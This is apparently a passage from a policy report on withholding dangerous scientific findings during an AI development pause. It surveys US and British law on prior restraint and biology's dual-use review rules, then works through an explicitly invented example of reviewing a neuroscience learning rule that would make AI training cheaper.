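Courts also limit the conditions an agency can put in a research contract. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in a government contract for research at Stanford on an artificial heart device. The clause would have let officials stop the university from publishing preliminary results that might mislead the public. The judge found it too vague and ruled that the government could not use the contract to control the researchers' speech. A clause covering results that "might help AI" would be similarly vague. A clause with a precise definition, a clear security reason and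 a short deadline would have a better chance in court.

### Why courts distrust bans in advance

A government order that forbids publication in advance is called a prior restraint. US courts are more reluctant to allow these orders than to allow punishment afterwards. If the government prosecutes an author after publication, the public has already seen the work, and a jury can decide whether it did any harm. With a prior restraint, a judge has to predict the harm from a text that almost nobody else can read.

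In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that the government could still prevent a few kinds of publication, such as reports of when troop ships will sail in wartime. In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which later judges have often used as the test, allows an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

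Publishing a learning algorithm might well meet this test's requirement of irreparable damage, because nobody can take back a published method. The damage would be less direct, because someone else would have to turn the finding into a training method, build an AI with it and lose control of the result. Whether the damage was immediate would depend on how much computing power the method saved.

The word "surely" is the biggest obstacle, because experts disagree about whether very capable AI would be disastrous, and a judge would hear from both sides.

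### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge decided that a magazine article did meet the test. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot, wrote it to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. He had never had access to secret documents. He read encyclopaedias and other public sources, toured weapons factories with the government's permission, and questioned the people he met there. From this he worked out roughly how an ordinary atomic explosion can compress and ignite a separate store of fusion fuel, the central idea of the hydrogen bomb.

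Early in 1979, the Department of Energy received the article, which the magazine had asked it to check for accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act covered the article no matter where Morland had found his information, and that technical information of this kind had no First Amendment protection. The magazine replied that the material was already public and that the Act was too vague to justify censorship.

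Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country to develop a bomb faster, though he accepted that it was not a set of instructions for building one at home. He compared this to the troop ships in *Near* and found that it also satisfied Stewart's test. In his view, the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history and because no statute had authorised an injunction against them, as the Atomic Energy Act did for the article. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

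The government could not keep the information secret. Officials had mistakenly declassified a report with detailed information about hydrogen bombs, and an investigator working for the magazine's side found it on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government had confirmed in its court statements which of Morland's ideas were right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, put much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers.

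The appeals court heard the case on 13 September. Three days later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed Hansen's letter, and the government dropped the case the next day. The case was then moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue, and the government did not prosecute anyone.

The injunction had lasted about six months. The case is the best precedent for restraining a technical publication, but it is a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, which other courts need not follow. No higher court decided whether the Act covers private work, or whether officials can censor information simply because it falls within the Act's definition. Warren relied on both the definition and his finding that publication would cause grave harm. The case also left open whether technical information has any First Amendment protection.

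A government trying to stop a paper on the cortex would have a weaker case than the one against Morland. No statute authorises an injunction against publishing neuroscience, just as none authorised one against publishing the Pentagon Papers. The officials who testified against Morland also knew that he was broadly right, because the government had built hydrogen bombs for decades. Nobody could testify as confidently about a new learning rule unless a government laboratory had tested it.

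### Cryptography

Cryptography is a closer precedent in some ways, because universities and companies could develop the mathematics without scarce materials. In the 1970s it stopped being mainly a government subject. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within weeks. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional.

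The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, then tried a voluntary approach. In 1980 it began working with the American Council on Education, which represents universities, on a system in which academic cryptographers would send their papers to the NSA for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway.

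Voluntary review raises few constitutional problems, and a government could offer it to neuroscientists immediately. It would work best with people who shared the government's concern. A company racing to publish, or a scientist who thought the pause was a mistake, could ignore it.

The later disputes were about computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him in effect that he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and federal judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1996 she ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1997 she ruled against those too.

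In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. People often cite this decision as proof that courts struck down export controls on an algorithm, but the later history complicates the claim:

- In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case.
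- In January 2000, before they did, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules. People could now post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.
- The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 because the government was no longer threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

Bernstein therefore won in the trial court and, for a few months, on appeal, but his case set no binding appellate precedent. The rules he challenged applied to working software more than to algorithms. The government at first treated his paper as an export too, but later said the paper did not need a licence. In a related case, the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

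Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted posting encryption programs online, which he wanted to do for a course. He lost in the trial court, which saw source code mainly as a device for performing a task. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still stands, but the court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back for reconsideration because the rules had since been relaxed, and said judges could consider what code does as well as what it expresses.

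The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged did not restrict printed explanations. A control on learning algorithms would have to cover scientific papers, because their equations are easy to turn into code, and this would make it harder to defend than the encryption rules.

### Procedures a court might accept

The Ninth Circuit panel based its objections on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, a censor must quickly either allow a film or go to court, where the censor has to prove that a ban is justified. In a 1971 case about obscene imports, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start court proceedings and allowed 60 days to complete them.

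The earlier draft rule for learning algorithms would be much slower. With 30 days for reporting and 90 for testing, an author might have to stay silent for four months before a judge saw the case. Courts might allow more time for national security than for pornography, but a legally safer rule would send any finding the laboratory wanted to publish to a judge within two weeks of submission. The judge could extend the secrecy if officials showed why the tests needed longer. The judge and the author's lawyers would also need security clearances so that they could discuss the finding itself.

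Governments have more freedom to restrict what people do with a method than what they publish about it. A ban on training AI with a particular learning rule would regulate conduct, much like a limit on training compute, so it would raise fewer free-speech problems. But it would be hard to enforce once the rule had been published.

### A comparison with Britain

British law gives the government more room. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can use export controls to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information only if the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. The minister makes that judgement when issuing the order. The Netherlands has required an export licence for influenza papers.

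Courts can still block publication. In 1986 the British government obtained injunctions to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The book came out in the United States in July 1987, but the injunctions stayed in force for another year. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 that they had been justified before the American publication but not afterwards. The European Convention on Human Rights allows prior restraints if courts examine them very carefully.

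A British government could therefore probably withhold a dangerous finding on weaker evidence than an American government would need. But it would have the same difficulty as the Energy Department had in 1979 once somebody published the finding elsewhere.

### What a treaty would require of national law

A treaty could make it less likely that a finding withheld in one country would be published in another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would rely on each member's own laws, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for these. The convention requires each member to make the banned activities a crime, both on its own territory and for its citizens abroad. A treaty on learning algorithms would also need a common definition of what it covers and a secure way to share withheld findings, or one country might publish what another had classified.

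In the United States, ratifying a treaty of this kind would probably not be enough to bind laboratories. Congress would also have to pass a law, which would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's leading opinion said that no treaty can give the government power that the Constitution denies it. For this reason, when the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it refused to accept a duty to ban war propaganda and certain kinds of hate speech if that would restrict speech protected by the Constitution.

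A similar exception could badly weaken a treaty on learning algorithms, because a paper published in the United States is available everywhere. But a treaty would also help the government seek an injunction in an American court. A judge has little reason to stop a laboratory from publishing if a rival abroad is free to publish the same result next month. If most countries with strong neuroscience had agreed to withhold such findings, an injunction would be more likely to prevent the harm, and so easier to justify.

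## Reviewing research before publication: the experience of biology

American biologists have dealt with dangerous findings for two decades, mostly without injunctions or secrecy orders. Officials and other scientists review risky work when researchers apply for funding, and they seldom interfere with publication. The few attempts to withhold details of a finished study have had discouraging results.

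### Experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They published the result, and critics worried that somebody might try the same with smallpox. Later that year, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. A committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then considered how to handle research that others could misuse.

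*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces today's oversight back to the 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. The committee behind it wanted other scientists to review these experiments before they began, and left decisions about publication to authors and journals.

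The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board defined dual-use research of concern as, roughly, legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to do serious harm. It also proposed a system for reviewing such research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when two papers on bird flu made the question urgent.

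### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams with US government funding investigated whether it could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam mutated the virus itself, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu strain. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

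Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. His paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*, and the advisory board examined both that autumn.

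In December the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health, such as better vaccines or early warning of dangerous mutations in birds. The board could only advise, since it had no legal power over either journal. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project on these grounds after they had been submitted.

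The board wanted some people to have the details. Public-health officials needed them to recognise the same mutations in wild viruses, and vaccine researchers could use them too. The plan was to publish shortened papers and send the full methods to approved people.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop research that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, to give governments time to decide what to do, but the moratorium lasted a year. It covered experiments but not the publication of the two papers.

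At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers, which had more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

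The board had come to think the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed, but it had also run into a practical problem. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". The board's first advice had depended on a distribution list that nobody had drawn up. There was also no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one.

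The Dutch government meanwhile told Fouchier that sending the paper to an American journal required an export licence, because European Union rules cover technology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court to establish that no licence had been necessary. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a district court read the exemption narrowly and sided with the government. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been necessary, because Erasmus already had one and so had nothing to gain from the case.

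The Dutch government could therefore require a licence before publication, which American export rules do not allow for research that scientists intend to publish. But it used this power only after Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and it granted the licence within weeks.

### The toxin that was not new

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about forty years. It came from a baby with botulism, and the standard antitoxins did not work against it in their tests. They and their colleagues asked to publish two papers on it without putting its gene sequence in a public database, since the sequence might help someone make the toxin, and the journal agreed.

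Other researchers questioned whether the toxin was a new type. When they analysed the gene, they found a hybrid of two known types, A and F. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later study showed that existing antitoxins could neutralise it after all, though much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. Scientists replaced the name "type H" with "FA". By early 2016, Pellett, Tepp and colleagues had purified the toxin so that laboratories could study it properly (*Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, 2016).

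*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats the case as one in which scientists tried to act responsibly but may have increased the risk. Announcing that a sequence is too dangerous to release draws attention to it, and withholding the sequence makes the claim of danger harder to check. A neuroscience laboratory could make a similar mistake by withholding a learning rule that seemed to make AI training a hundred times cheaper. If the laboratory had compared the rule with a badly tuned baseline, outsiders could not discover the error.

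### Review through funding, 2012 to 2024

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research in March 2012, shortly after the board's second vote on the H5N1 papers. It covered proposed research that involved one of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to transmit. A laboratory could check both lists before applying for funding.

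| Date | Policy | Work covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | One of 15 agents combined with one of seven effects | Made funding agencies assess the risks and review plans to reduce them |
| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | Making H5N1 spread between mammals through the air | Required approval from the department, above the agency offering the money |
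| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | The same as in 2012 | Made universities and other institutions oversee their own work |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | Stopped federal funding except in urgent cases |
| December 2017 | Health department's framework for pandemic pathogens | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Ended the pause and restored review by the department |
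| May 2024 | Combined policy | Dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Merged the two systems, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 |

The 2012 policy would have identified both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government could then have refused to pay for them or attached conditions, and the journals would not have faced a crisis.

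The H5N1 framework went further and set seven criteria that every covered project had to meet to get funding from the health department. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, so that researchers would not create a danger that would never otherwise exist. Another was that researchers expected to share the information widely, because otherwise the public would not get the health benefits that justified the risk. The department set this condition a year after officials had tried to keep two flu papers partly secret.

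Accidents at government laboratories in 2014, none of which involved a published paper, moved attention further away from publication. The laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The funding pause that followed was meant to prevent an escaped virus from starting a pandemic, and later policies have had to deal with both that danger and the misuse of information.

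### The July 2026 policy

The White House science office approved the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 20 July 2026. The text, by the United States Government (2026), replaces all the earlier dual-use policies and covers two categories of research. *Dangerous gain-of-function research* is work with a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

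- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

*International research of concern* is life-science research that involves foreign countries, institutions or people on a government list, or that could pose a threat and takes place in a country with inadequate oversight.

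The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for work involving listed foreign entities. It allows funding for other risky work abroad after an assessment of the threat and the local oversight. A project that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function research, and it can receive money if reviewers are satisfied that it will stay clear of the ban. The review works like this:

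1. The lead scientist decides whether the proposal falls under either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. A single national panel makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review.
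5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year.

The panel can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that their authors said were not covered. If researchers find during a project that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to payment, which would help the government sue them for fraud if they made a false statement.

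The provisions on publication are much weaker. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, the authors must describe their precautions and any conditions their funding places on sharing information. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" examining such papers more strictly than usual. The plan to reduce risks can include warning a journal before submission or limiting what the researchers share. An agency could therefore restrict publication by approving only a plan that restricts it, but it would have to do this before funding the work. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, though the policy gives no procedure for deciding what that includes.

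*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "not intended to impede" scientists who want to conduct or publish research. Under the new rules, the government would probably refuse to fund the H5N1 experiments. If someone else funded them, the policy would give officials no power to stop publication of the papers.

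The policy mostly does not cover private research. A university that receives federal life-science money must look for covered work in all its laboratories, including privately funded work, and report it once a year. The only risk to a company with no federal money is that ignoring the policy will count against it if it later applies for funding. The government acknowledges that stopping dangerous research nationwide would require Congress to act.

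Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a listed foreign entity, even if scientists use software to design new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. The policy does apply once someone proposes to make an organism designed this way.

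Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance for institutions. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects that officials have flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until that guidance is issued. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* was still advising its researchers to watch for it, so nobody yet knows how the national panel will apply the definitions.

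### Whether reviewers agree

A review system needs people who can recognise dangerous research and mostly agree about it. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports a 2021 test of this with 18 experts and 49 students. Each reviewer assessed up to four real projects from a student competition, using a version of the US government's assessment guide. One project made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and another used bacteria to produce psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. The reviewers rated each project's risk from 1 to 5 and chose among eight ways to manage it, ranging from extra training to stopping the work.

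Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and for some projects their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. They also disagreed considerably about what the teams should do. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could count as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent. The experts' average, 46 per cent, was close to the students' 48 per cent, but their answers varied more, so experience had apparently not brought them closer to agreement.

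The sample was small, and the reviewers volunteered. They also worked alone, although real committees discuss each case and may talk one another out of extreme positions. But discussion within a committee does nothing to make different committees agree. Suppose 40 per cent of qualified reviewers would call a certain project too risky, and each university picks five reviewers at random and takes a majority vote. The chance that a given committee rejects the project is

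10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

Two universities would then reach opposite decisions about the same project about 43 per cent of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). A single national panel avoids this, which is a good reason to have one. But the panel sees only what scientists and their institutions send it and what it finds in audits.

All four projects were outside the official lists of the time, so no institution would have had to review them. They were therefore hard cases, and reviewers might agree more about a listed pathogen. For the same reason, they are a fair guide to neuroscience, which has no list, and to the 2026 policy, which replaced the list of agents with a broader judgement about risk.

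Gillum and colleagues found that the people who run these systems have trouble with the wording too. In October 2024 they brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the combined policy issued that May. Participants called its language ambiguous and expected institutions to interpret it differently. One said that people in charge of applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants supported the policy's aims but wanted precise definitions and worked examples, which federal agencies had not provided.

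### Objections from both sides

Many microbiologists think the rules stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the July policy defines its categories so broadly that ending the research in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM 2026). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In 2014, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that nobody can accurately do the required weighing of risks and benefits, because research so often produces surprises.

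Biosecurity critics have nearly the opposite worry, that the reviews leave too much to people who want the research to go ahead and that outsiders cannot check the decisions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects under review. Epstein objects that the 2024 policy dropped the rule against making pathogens that nature was unlikely to produce.

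The 2026 policy addresses some of these criticisms with its national panel, audits and annual public report. But Lipsitch thinks it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Better drafting will not end the two sides' disagreement about how much risk to accept, but both have reason to dislike a vague rule. Under a vague rule, a cautious university will stop harmless projects, and a careless one will approve dangerous projects and be able to defend the decision.

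### What would carry over to neuroscience

Most of this system could also work for brain discoveries. Universities already know how to run review committees, and a national panel could settle the cases they found difficult. Random audits of work that laboratories had declared exempt would be especially useful, since a neuroscientist could easily fail to notice that a result mattered to AI. Neuroscientists could also be required to report an unexpected result within 24 hours, as virologists are. They could safely go on recording from synapses as long as they didn't share the result, whereas virologists have to stop the experiment because the virus itself is dangerous.

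Early review would help much less, because it depends on predicting what a project will produce. The H5N1 researchers set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could see the danger in the proposal. Someone who wants to study plasticity in the mouse cortex is very unlikely to find an algorithm that undermines a pause. Even if the chance of such a discovery were 20 per cent per decade, spread across a thousand projects, each project's chance would average about 1 in 5,000. The 2026 policy's definition of "potential" excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. By that standard, reviewers would clear nearly every neuroscience proposal, including one that would lead to such an algorithm.

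The mousepox experiment is a closer parallel to neuroscience than the H5N1 research. Nobody reading the original proposal would have expected a virus that could defeat a vaccine, and the researchers recognised the danger only when they saw the result. A review of neuroscience would likewise have to concentrate on finished findings. Reviewers could also agree more easily about what a paper contains than about what a project might discover.

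Biology's rules are strongest at stopping experiments, which they do by withdrawing funding. Neuroscience mainly needs a control on the publication of results, so that emulation research can continue, and there the July policy mostly makes suggestions to journals. A version for neuroscience would also have to drop the policy's exemption for computational work, because a program that runs a new learning rule is exactly what an AI developer would want, whereas in biology it still takes further work to get from software to a living virus. Proposals for Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict access to the most dangerous biological data, come closer to what neuroscience would need.

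Someone who reads a paper on a dangerous virus still has to obtain or build the virus, keep it alive and avoid catching it. Governments can inspect the laboratories that hold listed pathogens. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and American researchers with federal funding will soon have to buy from companies that do. These checks still work after a paper is published, which is part of the reason biologists can publish so much. The only comparable check on a learning rule is the limit on chips.

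Grant conditions would be less effective in neuroscience too, because they would not bind a company such as Flourish. But a government could require universities to report their privately funded work, as the July policy does.

Sharing a withheld finding with the people who need it might be easier than it was for H5N1. Flu surveillance involves health officials in nearly every country, including some with poor relations with the United States. Far fewer laboratories work on emulation, and a government could screen and approve their staff before there was anything to share. But the approved staff would also be the people best able to turn a learning rule into an AI system, so every approval would carry some risk. An official would have to manage the list of approved staff, and the experience with H5N1 suggests appointing that person before the first dangerous paper arrives.

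## Working a neuroscience result through review

Suppose a university laboratory is studying why mice lose memories after a stroke. It finds that shortly after a synapse in the cortex is active, a signal from elsewhere in the brain determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. A student fits equations to the recordings and uses them to train a small artificial network as a check. The network learns to classify images from one-fiftieth of the usual number of examples. Each example takes five times as much computing, so training takes about one-tenth of the usual total.

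Suppose also that a pause is in force, and that the law requires laboratories to submit for review any finding that explains credit assignment in enough detail for a programmer to simulate it. The laboratory, result, dates and measurements below are invented.

### Before the result

Screening the grant application would not have caught such an unexpected result, but it could have prepared the laboratory for one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that pathogen researchers classify their data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool, and that a committee check the classification by a guaranteed deadline.

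A neuroscience grant applicant could take ten minutes to answer whether the project might show how the brain assigns credit to synapses for later results. Answering yes would not delay the grant, but the laboratory would get a named contact at the review office, encrypted file storage, and instructions for what to do if a model trained surprisingly well. Under Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, each country would similarly have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near restricted subjects and tells them where the boundaries are.

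### Reporting a surprise

The student's network succeeds on day 0, and the finding is secret from then on. The student tells only the head of the laboratory, who files a confidential report on day 3.

Article IX would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Energy Department's procedures for sensitive data and from government instructions for cleaning up after classified information gets onto the wrong computer. For the plasticity rule, containment would mean finding every earlier version of the equations, including those on slides from laboratory meetings and on collaborators' laptops.

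Under the draft, the national agency would share its reports with a division of the treaty's technical body in which every member country has a representative. Article X would also require the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. This is a serious weakness, because a report that included the equations would give them to the two governments best able to exploit them in secret. It would be safer to report only that a finding exists, roughly how large its effect is and where the laboratory is keeping it. Inspectors could then examine it on site.

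Article IX also calls for penalizing restricted research, and the student may have broken the rules by training the network. A laboratory that expects punishment will keep quiet, so the law should promise immunity for accidental results that scientists report on time. Scientists also worry about losing credit to a rival. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that current incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice. The review office could give the laboratory a dated certificate to prove, once the secrecy ended, that it had the result first.

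### Triage and testing

A neuroscientist and a machine-learning engineer at the review office read the report within a week. They would release an ordinary plasticity curve immediately. For harder cases, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests asking how much a finding adds to what is already public, and how many other necessary pieces of information are missing. The piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. Theorists have published many guesses about credit assignment, but nobody has published a measured rule that works this well, so the report goes to a full assessment.

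The neuroscientists check whether the brain uses the rule. They ask whether it predicts recordings that the student did not use to fit it, and whether mice stop learning when the signal is blocked. A rule that is wrong about the brain could still be dangerous, because it might train AI well. But it would be useless for emulation, so officials would have no reason to share it with emulation researchers.

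The machine-learning reviewers start by tuning the standard method as carefully as the student tuned the new one. The saving on a small training run drops from tenfold to threefold. They then try larger runs:

| Compute used by the standard method | Saving from the new rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3-fold |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 6-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 12-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (extrapolated) | 24-fold |

The comparison at 10²² FLOP takes about eight days on sixteen H100s, nearly all of it for the standard method. If the trend continues, a hidden cluster of that size could match a prohibited two-year training run in a month. The trend may not continue, and a rule that works on images may fail on language, so the reviewers test a language model too. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, and considers information that would reduce the uncertainty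 very valuable. This supports paying for the larger tests, provided the reviewers delete the trained networks afterwards.

### Five possible decisions

Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to make such decisions, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. Suppose a panel of five experts decides by majority vote.

| Decision | What happens to the plasticity rule | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
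|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | The paper, data and code appear as usual | Tests show little gain for AI | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Delay | Everything appears after a fixed period | Officials need time to finish tests or lower the compute limits | The danger may be just as great later |
| Remove details | The paper describes the signal but leaves out the equations, code and timing data | The details are hard to work out | Readers learn where to look |
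| Tiered access | Approved researchers use the rule under supervision | Emulation or medical research needs it | Any user could leak it |
| Withhold | Only the laboratory and the officials have it | The gain is very large and few people need the rule | Emulation researchers have to do without it |

A twelvefold saving is too large to publish, and a delay of a few months would not make publication much safer. Removing details would probably fail, because the most valuable information is that a particular signal controls learning. Another laboratory that knew this could measure the timing and fit its own equations. Emulation researchers badly need the rule, so the panel chooses tiered access. The panel also lets the original laboratory publish its results on strokes, as long as they do not reveal the signal.

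### Borrowing access rules from biology

The panel would need to decide who could use the rule and how. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels apply to new data on pathogens, which AI developers could use to train models that help design dangerous viruses.

There is some evidence that restricting data would help. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of the training data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

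The last column below is a sketch for neuroscience. Each level keeps the controls of the levels before it.

| Level | Pathogen data | Added controls | Possible neural equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None | Connectomes, brain images, ordinary plasticity curves |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Registered users, download logs, limits on bulk downloads | Large sets of recordings of synapses changing as an animal learns |
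| 2 | Data on how animal viruses jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Verified identities, hardware keys, hidden marks to trace leaks | The same recordings with the signals that reach each synapse |
| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use; work inside a secure facility | A fitted credit-assignment rule or its code, with a small or unknown gain for AI |
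| 4 | Data on variants that are worse than known natural ones, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance and the closest monitoring | A rule or code with a large measured gain for AI |

The secure facility at levels 3 and 4 is a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to the data, and results can leave only after someone has checked them. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the data but nobody should be able to download it anonymously.

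Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence, without the measurements that levels 3 and 4 protect. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much, since designers can often use unrelated or widely available data. The neural column is even more speculative, because there is much less evidence about which recordings would help an AI developer.

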